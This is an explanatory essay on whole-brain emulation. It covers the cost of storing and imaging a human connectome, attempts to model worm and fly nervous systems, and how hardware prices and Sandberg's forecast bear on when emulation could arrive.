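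The raw images would fill 2.4 zettabytes at two bytes per voxel, about 15 percent of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. Compression should make this manageable. One method shrinks such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would leave about 19 exabytes, and a large commercial data centre can hold several exabytes. The finished wiring diagram would take up less than a petabyte, assuming 10^14 synapses at 8 bytes each, which is about three million times less than the raw images. Engineers could in theory delete the images after tracing, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect the first projects to keep them, in case an emulation needs details that the wiring diagram leaves out.

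### Cheaper ways to map

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) compares electron microscopy with two alternatives, expansion microscopy and X-rays. It concludes that a mouse connectome might be possible soon but that a human one is further off.

#### Expansion microscopy

Ordinary light microscopes can't resolve details smaller than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by embedding the tissue in a gel that swells in water, pulling everything in it apart evenly. In 2025 a method called LICONN expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction and reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. It allowed neurons to be traced about as accurately as with the best electron microscopy. LICONN can also label particular proteins, which show two things that electron microscopy reveals very little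 about: whether a synapse excites or inhibits, and where neurons are joined by direct electrical junctions.

LICONN imaged only a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, which took 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. At that speed, a mouse brain would take about 370 microscope-years. A 91-beam electron microscope would take 80, but it is much more expensive. ExA-SPIM is over 50 times faster than LICONN and costs at most $250,000. It can image an entire expanded mouse brain in a day, but at a resolution of 250 nanometres or worse, which is too coarse to trace every neuron. If ExA-SPIM's speed could be combined with LICONN's resolution, about 1,700 microscopes could image a human brain in a decade.

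Nobody has expanded anything close to the size of a human brain. Expanded 16-fold in each dimension, a human brain would fill about 5 cubic metres, and technicians would have to process it in pieces that all swelled by the same amount. Zanichelli and colleagues list distortion and differences between batches among the unsolved problems.

#### Protein barcodes

Barcoding makes tracing errors less important. Viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own random combination of them. If software loses track of an axon, it can look for the same combination further along. E11 Bio's system, PRISM, uses 18 proteins and fivefold expansion. In 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, PRISM made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as labelling with a single colour and matched fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

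A human brain would need more than these 18 proteins, which give about 262,000 combinations if each is either present or absent. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 proteins, which give 33 million combinations, about 10 million human neurons would still share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. These are only about one in 8,000 neurons, and their positions would help to tell many of them apart.

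The harder problem is getting the barcodes into the cells. A virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of cells. Since neurons have to make the proteins themselves, the virus has to be delivered while the brain is alive. Anyone hoping to have their brain copied this way would need gene therapy throughout the brain before they died, and the method can't work on brains that are already preserved.

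#### X-rays

X-rays pass through thick tissue, so imaging with them could avoid most of the slicing. An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image a whole human brain and has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to finish in a little over two years of continuous imaging. But its images have a resolution of 300 nanometres, six times the width of the finest axons, and it does not plan to resolve synapses.

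Other researchers have used X-rays to image individual synapses at better than 40 nanometres in frozen samples embedded in radiation-resistant resin, but not over large volumes. The work also requires a synchrotron, which is a particle accelerator the size of a large building, and existing synchrotrons are heavily oversubscribed. One proposal is to expand the tissue first, so that faster, coarser X-ray imaging could resolve synapses.

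### The steps that depend on computing

If proofreading becomes as cheap as PATHFINDER suggests, aligning and tracing would be the largest cost in a human connectome, at $1.9 trillion out of about $3 trillion. E11 Bio doesn't say how much of Wellcome's figure for this step is for computing, but it is probably most, since H01 alone needed thousands of Google's AI processors. If computing were the whole cost, a tenfold fall in its price would save about $1.7 trillion. Cheaper storage would help too, especially with expansion microscopy, where every extra protein label adds another set of images. AI proofreading also runs on AI processors, so cheaper computing would let researchers use larger models that leave fewer errors for people to fix.

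Moving the data should be less of a problem. Imaging a human brain in one year would produce about 600 terabits a second, or 5 terabits a second after compression. The network inside a Google data centre can carry 13,000 terabits a second.

Better chips would help little with the steps that involve tissue. Staining and expansion depend on how fast chemicals spread, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that preparation takes at least several weeks however many people work on it. Improving slicing, microscope time and the delivery of barcodes also depends on better instruments and biology. Schons thinks AI will greatly speed up some parts of the work, but expects these physical steps to limit how fast it can go overall.

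## From a wiring diagram to a working model

Biologists published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, in 1986, but nobody has yet produced a validated emulation of it. Zanichelli and colleagues say that ordinary consumer hardware can easily run a model this small, so computing power isn't the obstacle. The sixth premise assumes that researchers know what each neuron and synapse does with its inputs and how it changes with experience, but they still lack much of this knowledge.

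### What the map leaves out

A working model needs several things besides the wiring, and electron microscopy supplies little of the information.

| Missing feature | What it determines | What an electron-microscope map shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | No direct evidence, though software can predict which transmitter a neuron releases |
| Strength | How far one spike moves the receiving neuron | A rough clue, from the number and size of synapses |
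| Ion channels | Whether a neuron fires steadily, in bursts or not at all | Almost nothing |
| Gap junctions | Where current flows directly between neurons | An incomplete set |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | How chemicals alter neurons, including ones with no synapse between them | Almost nothing about which cells respond |
| Glia (non-neuronal cells) | How support cells affect signalling | Their shapes, but not their effects |
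| Learning rules | How synapses change with experience | Nothing, since the map records a single moment |

Neuropeptides are short protein fragments that drift between cells and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of them and about 150 receptors, and biologists have identified 461 matching peptide-receptor pairs. *Molecular topography of an entire nervous system* (Taylor, Santpere and colleagues, 2021) measured gene activity in all 118 classes of the worm's neurons and found that each class has its own combination of neuropeptide genes and receptors. Some neuropeptides act within seconds, so a model can't treat them all as a slow background influence.

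In 2023 Randi and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts its signals. They activated neurons with light while recording the rest of the brain, and measured the effects between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also communicate outside their synapses.

### The same wiring can behave differently

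Suppose two neurons inhibit each other, and each has a steady input that would make it fire 10 times a second on its own. If w is the strength of the inhibition, their firing rates are

A = 10 − w × B

B = 10 − w × A

with a minimum of zero. If w is 0.5, both neurons settle at 6.7 spikes a second. If w is 2, the balance is unstable, and whichever neuron gets slightly ahead silences the other and fires at 10 spikes a second. Now suppose that the neurons also tire as they fire. Once the active neuron drops below 5 spikes a second, the silent one starts up again and takes over, until it tires in turn. The pair now produces a rhythm. A connectome could look identical in all three cases, with two neurons and a synapse in each direction.

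Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found a similar ambiguity in a much larger circuit. They built 50 models with identical wiring and trained each one to detect motion. In a living fly, a neuron called T4c responds to upward motion. It did so in some of the models, but in others it responded to downward motion or had no preferred direction. In the downward models, one of T4c's input neurons that should respond to brightening light responded to dimming light instead, and another did the reverse.

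The three groups of models performed almost equally well on the task, with an average error of 5.297 for the correct group, 5.316 for the group that preferred downward motion and 5.357 for the group with no preference. A modeller who knew only the wiring and how well the circuit detected motion would have had only a weak reason to choose the correct group.

### Why the worm is still unfinished

The 1986 map, which combines tissue from several animals, has about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Even between worms of the same age and sex, as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ. The map is therefore a good guide to the species but less reliable for any one worm.

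*The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) attributes the lack of an emulation mainly to missing data. It cites the neuroscientists Cori Bargmann and Eve Marder, who wrote in 2013 that a wiring diagram alone would not reveal "the dynamics of even two neurons". A modeller also needs to know the strength and timing of the connections and the properties of each cell.

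The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, had to work without most of this information. Researchers had recorded only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm's developers estimated the rest from related channels in other species. Their model can crawl, but signals pass only from its nervous system to its body, so it can't use its senses to correct its movements. Unlike the real worm, it also can't follow chemicals, seek a preferred temperature or learn. Haspel and colleagues praise the project's use of existing knowledge about the worm's muscles and the physics of swimming, but say nobody had done the experiments needed for a faithful simulation.

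BAAIWorm, a model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, includes feedback from the body and its surroundings. It has 96 muscles and 136 neurons, and each neuron is divided into small compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. Zhao and colleagues checked five neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the properties of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between the neurons' activity resembled those in recordings of living worms.

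That resemblance therefore results from fitting and is not an independent test. The model also contains only 45 percent of the worm's neurons, half the proportion that Zanichelli and colleagues require for a "whole brain", and reproduces one kind of behaviour. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) is similarly limited to the activity of neurons that help control movement. No worm model yet accounts for neuropeptides.

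Another approach is to predict the recordings without modeling the biology. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to roughly two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be a simulation in the strict sense, because the networks predict activity without representing the cells and synapses that cause it.

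### What fly models get right

#### A whole-brain model with one free parameter

The fruit fly provides a more encouraging test. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled over 127,000 neurons as identical integrate-and-fire units. They took the connections from the fly connectome and used predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether its connections excite or inhibit. They took all other parameters from earlier studies except the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron, which they set to 0.275 millivolts. With these settings, about 160 synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

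Researchers activate some sensory neurons in the model and see which other neurons respond. When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model's MN9 fired. MN9 is a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. It fired in all 100 runs with the real wiring but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths, so the result depends on the wiring diagram.

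They then tested the model's predictions on living flies, using light to switch particular neurons on or off. Across 164 predictions, 91 percent agreed with the experiments. A large share came from one screen of 106 cell types, in which Shiu and colleagues asked whether activating each type would extend the proboscis:

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
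| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 percent. But most types had no effect, so always guessing "no" would have scored 87 percent. More impressively, 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct, although it missed 4 of the 14 types that had an effect. Excluding the screen, its overall success rate was 84 percent.

Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments in living flies confirmed both predictions. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The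 model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and experiments confirmed this. Someone looking only at the direct connections would probably have expected the second group to activate it strongly too.

The failures match gaps in the model. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so it can't show what happens when one neuron inhibits another that is normally active. This may explain why it wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would not trigger feeding. It also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, and the model leaves these out. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene in Usnea cells that flies need to process neuropeptides, feeding changed much as it did when the cells were silenced.

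These predictions are mostly about whether a neuron becomes active or a movement starts. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and the model leaves out learning, gap junctions and internal states such as hunger. Its results are strong evidence that wiring and transmitter signs explain a good deal about simple reflexes, but an emulation would also have to get timing, moods and memories right.

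#### A visual system trained to see motion

Lappalainen and colleagues modelled a smaller part of the fly with a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers, including how quickly each type responds and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. They trained the network on film clips, adjusting these numbers until it could detect the motion in the clips, and used no recordings of neural activity to set them.

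They compared the ten best models with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or dimming light, and the models' median response was correct for all 32. The best model got 30 right. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the fly's main motion-detecting neurons, and correctly predicted that the neurons that feed them have no preferred direction. One clear mistake was their prediction of how a neuron called Tm4 responds to brief flashes.

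These comparisons used facts biologists already knew, whereas Shiu and colleagues also ran new experiments. The models do make new predictions, including that a cell type called TmY3 detects motion by a separate route.

Lappalainen and colleagues also left out parts of the method to see which mattered, and found that the accurate results needed both detailed wiring and training. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the models still predicted responses to light and dark well, but predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly. Models trained on the task but given only the connections between cell types, not between individual neurons, predicted activity poorly.

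This is promising for brain emulation because it suggests that researchers may not have to measure every property of every neuron. But the method depends on knowing what the circuit is for. Biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades, but nobody could specify a comparable task for most patches of human cortex. The method may work less well in densely connected circuits. In tests on artificial networks, predicted and true activity had a correlation of 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80 percent did. When the modellers also had estimates of connection strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9.

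#### Flies with virtual bodies

By 2026, claims about an uploaded fly had reached the press. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites an article in The Verge headed "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer". Putting a brain model in a virtual body is a reasonable next step, and detailed mechanical models of the fly's body already exist. But realistic movement is weak evidence for the brain model unless the modeller shows that the model produces it. The connectome that Shiu and colleagues used lacks some of the neurons that carry commands to the nerve cord, which controls the legs. A virtual fly based on it would need some other program to coordinate its steps, and that program could make even a poor brain model look lifelike.

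The 2026 maps that cover both the brain and the nerve cord should allow a fairer test. Modellers could predict how silencing particular neurons would change a fly's movement, then silence those neurons in living flies and count the correct predictions. Shiu and colleagues have already done this for feeding.

### Why watching neurons is not enough

Recording more activity from living brains may not be enough to fill in the missing numbers, because different causes can produce the same activity. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may drive B, B may drive A, or a third neuron may drive both. Models based on any of these explanations can fit the recording equally well, and their predictions differ only when someone activates A alone.

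Haspel and colleagues argue that passive recordings can't establish what a neuron does. They want to measure each neuron's input-output function, the rule that gives its output for any combination of inputs and internal state. This requires activating its inputs, separately and together, while recording its output. They cite earlier work showing that neurons with different properties can produce the same behaviour, so matching behaviour is not enough either.

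Artificial networks have the same problem. Huang, Singh and colleagues trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and found that networks with similar performance could work very differently inside (*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2025). Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their connection strengths less alike.

Knowing the wiring narrows the range of activity a network could produce, but often not enough to predict it. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* describes a theoretical study in which a "student" network has the same connections as a "teacher" but different neuron and synapse properties. Even after the student learned the teacher's task, its activity often differed from the teacher's. An abstract from the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024) reports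 that recording a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity.

That result makes passive recording look more useful than Haspel and colleagues suggest, but the student and teacher were the same kind of network, so the student only had to find the right parameter values. A model of a real brain may be missing whole processes, such as signalling by neuropeptides, and could still fit recordings well. Stimulating neurons is a better way to reveal such omissions. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* found that some biological features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved models' predictions of how circuits respond to stimulation, both in simulated data and in mice.

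#### A plan to test every neuron in the worm

Haspel and colleagues propose to do this for the whole worm. They would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive switch, so that in most animals a flash would activate one, two or three random neurons. A microscope would record the responses of all the other neurons, in ten worms at a time. A coloured labelling system identifies each neuron, so researchers can combine results from different animals.

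One automated set-up could test about 50,000 worms a year, which by the plan's estimate is enough to measure the effects of stimulating all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. Testing larger combinations is harder because there are about 4.5 million possible groups of three, although many of those neurons share no target and may not need testing together. The plan also leaves out learning, because the recordings last only minutes. Even if it fully succeeded, the simulated worm would behave normally for a while but couldn't form memories.

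To account for individual differences, Haspel and colleagues would build perhaps 1,000 versions of the model, with properties drawn from the measured range, and check that they vary as much as 1,000 real worms. Zanichelli and colleagues support experiments of this kind but note that Haspel's group hasn't published a budget. Existing recordings are far from the goal. One of the best datasets covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 freely moving worms, with fewer than two measurements a second.

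#### Larger brains

Testing every pair of neurons is impractical in a fly and impossible in a human. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests using the wiring to choose the most useful experiments for mapping how strongly each neuron influences the others (the effectome). Its analysis predicts that activity in the fly brain is divided among many small groups of neurons that hardly affect one another, so researchers could study one group at a time. Experiments still have to confirm that the groups are this independent.

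For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning how structure relates to function in small animals, then using that relationship to predict what neurons in a scanned brain do. Some of the tools exist already, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes one called Patch-seq, which measures the shape, gene activity and electrical behaviour of the same living cell in tissue outside the body. With enough of these measurements, researchers might be able to infer how each neuron behaves from a scan that included molecular labels.

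Nobody has shown that this works for a whole brain. The worm may be a poor guide, because most of its neurons use gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, and it is unusually reliant on chemical signals outside synapses. Flies and fish are closer to mammals in this respect. A catalogue of cell types would give each type's typical properties. These might be enough to emulate a generic human brain, but they could miss differences that matter in a copy of one person.

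### Building a cortex from general principles

Cannell's plan avoids much of this work because it doesn't copy any particular person's brain. It assumes that the cortex has a canonical circuit, an arrangement of neurons that repeats throughout and does much the same job everywhere. Engineers would need to know this circuit and its learning rule. Cannell believed in 2011 that researchers already knew the cortex's basic operation and were fairly close to understanding the whole circuit.

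There is little sign that he was right about the timing. Two years later, Hasler and Marr, who shared his confidence in the hardware, still considered the learning rules an open question. Engineers also didn't need a brain-sized machine to test the idea. Existing computers can run the cortical benchmark many times faster than real time, and a correct learning rule should be useful at that scale. But the benchmark model doesn't learn to do anything.

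Steven Byrnes makes a more careful case for working from principles in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of things people can.) He accepts that evolution may use neurons in bizarre ways. He compares this to a circuit of 37 logic gates that a computer evolved by trial and error in 1996. The circuit worked partly through stray electromagnetic effects and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips.

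Byrnes's main biological example is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. According to a book he quotes, decades of work on its wiring and electrical activity have not fully explained how it works. But its output is a simple rhythm that can be produced with one line of code. Byrnes argues that whenever a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and write a program that does the same, even if they never understand how the neurons do it.

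Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform system that learns patterns and uses them to predict and act. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the full design of a worm's nervous system, because engineers know what they want intelligence to do, whereas any detail of a worm's neurons might be an accident or an adaptation to some rare situation. He expects this to lead to AGI within a few decades, but calls that a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists disagree.

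Byrnes's argument doesn't support Cannell's claim that the necessary knowledge already existed. Byrnes says the neocortex uses some techniques that people understand and some that they don't. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks control instincts. A commenter on his essay adds that a human-like cortex needs the right connections between regions and signals from older parts of the brain, for example to mark speech as worth attending to. A child's upbringing depends on those signals, so a cortex raised without them might not develop into anything much like a human mind.

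Even if the method works, it may not produce an emulation. A program that replaces the lobster's neurons with one line of code produces the right rhythm by a different mechanism, so it is a simulation in the strict sense. The same would be true of a program that thinks as well as a person but shares only the cortex's general methods. Byrnes says explicitly that he means copying the brain's algorithms, not details such as spiking neurons.

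Cannell's artificial cortex is harder to classify because he wanted to reproduce the circuit itself. If its neurons and synapses worked like real ones, it could count as an emulation of a typical human cortex. Researchers could test it by checking whether a group of artificial brains varies in the same way as a group of living ones, as Haspel and colleagues plan to do with their worms. It still would not meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard, which requires an accurate connectome. The fly results suggest that this requirement is reasonable, because when Lappalainen and colleagues gave their models only the general pattern of connections between cell types, the models no longer predicted what individual neurons do.

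The principles-based approach is therefore a plausible way to build a brain-like mind, but it can't preserve an existing one. When a reader asked about uploading, someone who appears to be Byrnes replied that he doubted even a scan of every neuron and synapse would be enough for the copy to feel and act like the same person. He suggested that other processes, perhaps involving glia and especially in the brainstem, would cause too many errors.

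## What waiting for better chips would change

An emulation project that needs a more powerful computer can wait for better transistors, arrange existing transistors better or buy more chips. Waiting helps most with arithmetic, but memory and communication are the main limits on today's brain models.

### How fast the hardware is improving

If past trends continue for another ten years, peak processor speed will rise about 240-fold, memory bandwidth about tenfold, and bandwidth between processors about fivefold. Processors would then spend even more of their time waiting for data than they do now.

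Memory cells are also shrinking slowly. The density of SRAM rose about ninefold between the 32-nanometre chips of about 2010 and the 2-nanometre chips of about 2025, whereas doubling every two years would have raised it 180-fold. In the newest processes, the cells have nearly stopped shrinking. Logic transistors can shrink further. In a later essay, *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell expected their density to rise about another hundredfold from its 2021 level, which would take until about 2034 if it doubled every two years.

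Moravec wrote in 2009 that computing costs had fallen more slowly since 1990, so he moved his date for affordable brain-level hardware later. Grace (2015) knew of no evidence for the slowdown. For AI processors, the price trend depends on whether the buyer needs arithmetic or memory. Nvidia's V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020, performed 10^14 operations a second and had up to 32 gigabytes of memory. An H100 performs ten times as many operations a second and has 80 gigabytes. If it costs $30,000, a dollar buys about three times as much arithmetic as it did in 2020 but slightly less memory.

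Memory could stay expensive for years. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the chief executive of SK Hynix, a leading maker of the stacked memory in AI processors, expects the current shortage to last through 2030.

Better layouts and software can bring large gains with the same transistors. On the cortical benchmark, new software alone made SpiNNaker 20 times faster, and the Graphcore processors used less than a fifth as much energy as a GPU made with a newer process. But engineers can move memory next to computation only once, so this kind of gain doesn't repeat every two years.

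Buying more chips is the quickest way to get more memory, if factories can supply them. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* called GPU production by far the tightest limit on brain-scale AI, because Nvidia was then making only a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year. At that rate, a project could have bought 20,000 GPUs but would have had to wait decades for 20 million.

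### What a human-scale cluster would cost

Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest kind of neuron would need about 20,000 GPUs. This is consistent with the 1 to 3 petabytes of memory that Zanichelli and colleagues give for such a model. Together, 20,000 H100s have 1.6 petabytes, or 16 bytes for each of 10^14 synapses. At $30,000 each, the GPUs would cost $600 million. If each one draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the cluster would use 28 megawatts. Renting the GPUs at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour.

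With event-driven software, the cluster might run the model at close to the speed of a living brain, but nobody has shown this.

The table shows how price and power would change if both halved every two years, the pace of Moore's Law, or every five years, which is closer to the record for SRAM. The bottom two rows are for a model that needs a thousand times as much hardware. By comparison, the 2008 roadmap estimates that the electrophysiology level needs 10,000 times as many operations as a spiking network.

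| Model and trend | Today | In five years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking, halving every two years | $600 million, 28 MW | $106 million, 5 MW | $19 million, 0.9 MW |
| Spiking, halving every five years | $600 million, 28 MW | $300 million, 14 MW | $150 million, 7 MW |
| A thousand times costlier, halving every two years | $600 billion, 28,000 MW | $106 billion, 4,900 MW | $19 billion, 880 MW |
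| A thousand times costlier, halving every five years | $600 billion, 28,000 MW | $300 billion, 14,000 MW | $150 billion, 7,000 MW |

Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts the largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. The spiking model's cluster would use 3 percent of that. Waiting ten years would save a lot of money, but a wealthy company or government could afford the cluster now.

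The more computationally demanding model would need 30 such data centres today. After ten years on the faster trend, it would just fit in one. On the slower trend it would still need more than seven, so a project might have to wait decades or accept a much slower emulation. However, running the emulation slowly doesn't help if the model is too big for the machine's memory.

The faster trend is hard to believe for either price or power. The memory shortage makes a rapid fall in prices unlikely before 2030, and Cannell argues that transistors can't become much more energy-efficient.

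### How much efficiency is left

Cannell's argument starts from heat, which constantly disturbs the electrons in a circuit. A bit needs enough energy to stand out from this noise. He puts the minimum at about 0.1 electronvolts for a bit that is often wrong and 1 electronvolt for a reliable one. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt supply.)

The same minimum applies to wires, which he treats as chains of segments about a nanometre long. If each segment uses 1 electronvolt to pass on a bit, sending the bit a millimetre takes roughly 100 femtojoules, close to what real chip wires use.

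By this estimate, GPUs in 2021 used about 100 times the minimum energy each time a transistor switched. But each transistor also sends its signal along a wire of perhaps ten segments, so Cannell thought the true gap was closer to tenfold, and he expected chips to improve by less than that in practice. If he is right, the model in the table that needs more power could never use much less than 2,800 megawatts on conventional chips, which is three times the power of Colossus 2.

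Cannell expected much more from changing the layout. In a GPU, a synaptic strength travels about 3 centimetres from the memory chips to the processor, which takes about 3 picojoules per bit. A brain-sized network has about 10^15 bits of strengths, so reading them all takes 3 kilojoules, and doing so 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts. In a brain, the strengths stay in place and only the neurons' signals travel long distances. There are about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, so he estimated that moving only these signals is about 10,000 times as efficient.

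The saving is smaller for an event-driven emulation, which reads each synaptic strength only when a spike arrives. At one spike per neuron per second, the same calculation gives 3 kilowatts. The best full-scale result on the cortical benchmark implies 1.3 megawatts for a whole brain, over 400 times as much, so most of the energy goes to things the calculation leaves out. Better software and layouts could save much of that energy even if Cannell is right about transistors.

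#### Objections to the energy argument

Readers of *Brain Efficiency* questioned both the physics and its importance. One could not find a source for the wire formula and doubted that a wire's minimum energy use grows with length in this way. In an ordinary chip, though, much of the energy is used to charge and discharge the wires. When Cannell used his model to calculate how much charge a wire should hold, the result closely matched a reader's estimate for a real wire. The match supports his figure for ordinary wires but does not prove that better ones are impossible. Another reader pointed out that a standard network cable uses somewhat less energy per bit, for its length, than Cannell's lowest figure.

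Readers also objected to Cannell's claim that a much smaller brain would overheat. He calculated that a brain a tenth as wide, with the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin. He assumed it would lose heat only by radiation, which is not how brains or chips keep cool. One reader calculated that water flowing quickly through a pipe with a cross-section of 100 square centimetres could carry away about 400 megawatts. The overheating claim is the weakest part of the essay, but the estimate of transistor efficiency doesn't depend on it.

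The most practical objection was that energy is cheap. A plane uses more energy than a bird, but people still fly because it gets them to New York quickly. Cannell largely accepted this for AI, since a human worker costs at least 10,000 times as much as the energy the worker uses. Energy is also a small expense for the spiking model's cluster, since 28 megawatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $25 million a year, or 4 percent of the price of the processors. Efficiency would matter much more for the model that needs 28,000 megawatts, because a project might be unable to get that much power at any price.

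### Sandberg's forecast

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when emulation might arrive by generating 100,000 possible futures. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random from a range the modeller considers plausible, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results are spread. For each future, the model draws:

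- the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on the roadmap's detailed electrophysiology level
- the project's budget for computers, from $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely
- the future price of computing, from a curve that levels off as computers approach a limit
- the year in which serious work on scanning and interpreting brains begins, at some point in the next 30 years
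- the time needed to develop scanning, about ten years on average
- the time needed for the neuroscience, with a much wider spread

The hardware is ready when the budget can buy enough computing power to run one emulation in real time. The first emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. If scanning is ready in 2037, hardware in 2045 and neuroscience in 2050, the first emulation arrives in 2050, and cheaper computers would not make it arrive sooner.

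The results depend heavily on the price curve. Sandberg fitted the main version to one historical dataset, then tried a second dataset and a curve with no lower limit on prices.

| Price curve | Median date | Middle half of dates | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dataset, prices level off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 8% | 35% |
| Second dataset, prices level off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 17% | 51% |
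| Prices fall steadily forever | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually | – | – |

The dates in the first two rows cover only the futures in which emulation arrives. Hardware never becomes good enough in 20 percent of the futures in the main version and in 51 percent with the second dataset. Changing only the dataset made neuroscience the most common last obstacle instead of hardware.

In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the first version of the model, in which computing costs approached a permanent minimum by about 2040. He found it very implausible that costs would stop falling so soon, while artificial computers were still much more expensive than brains. He also pointed out that if budgets never grow, economic growth must have stopped too. Sandberg later added the steady fall in the last row, which removes the minimum but delays emulation by half a century. A steady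 curve has to fit the whole history of computing, so it misses the faster progress after 2000.

Hardware often comes last in the model because Sandberg assumed a demanding level of detail and a modest budget. The roadmap's electrophysiology level needs 10^22 operations a second, or about 10 million H100s. At $30,000 each, those would cost $300 billion. If prices halve every two years, the cost will fall to $1 billion in about 2043 and to $1 million in about 2063. With a spiking model and a budget of $1 billion, the hardware would be ready now.

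Sandberg also left out memory, because he expected computers to have enough storage many years before enough processing power. For spiking models, processing power has instead become sufficient before memory, so faster arithmetic does little to reduce the number of processors a cluster needs. He warned readers to take his predictions with "a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses.

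### If the knowledge arrives after the hardware

Better chips might not make the first emulation arrive sooner, but they would affect how many emulations people could run once it arrived. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examined the claim that cheap, powerful hardware will soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg summarised their response in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

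If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI will probably need about the biggest computer its builders can afford, leaving little capacity to run copies. But if researchers still lack an essential idea when the hardware is ready, computers will keep improving while they look for it. By the time they find it, they will have much more computing power than one AI needs. Shulman and Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang. The owners could use it to run many copies at once or to run the AI faster.

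Sandberg noted that brain emulation could also have a hardware overhang if neuroscience is what holds it back. In his 2014 model, he measured the overhang by how many emulations $1 million worth of computers could run when the first one arrives. If hardware comes last, they can run at most one. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, the most typical results are below 1,000, but a quarter of these futures allow several billion. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases, which combine a very simple brain with a very late breakthrough.

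The amount of warning would also differ. If hardware is the last obstacle, people will see working emulations of smaller animals for years before anyone can afford a human one. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of no apparent progress. Sandberg suggested that work on scanning and neuroscience could reduce the risk of a sudden breakthrough by making hardware the last obstacle.

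For a spiking model, today's overhang is modest. If researchers learned everything else they needed tomorrow, a 946-megawatt data centre could run about 34 emulations at 28 megawatts each. In ten years, the same power could run about 135 on the slower trend or over 1,000 on the faster one. If emulation needs a thousand times as much hardware, there is no overhang.

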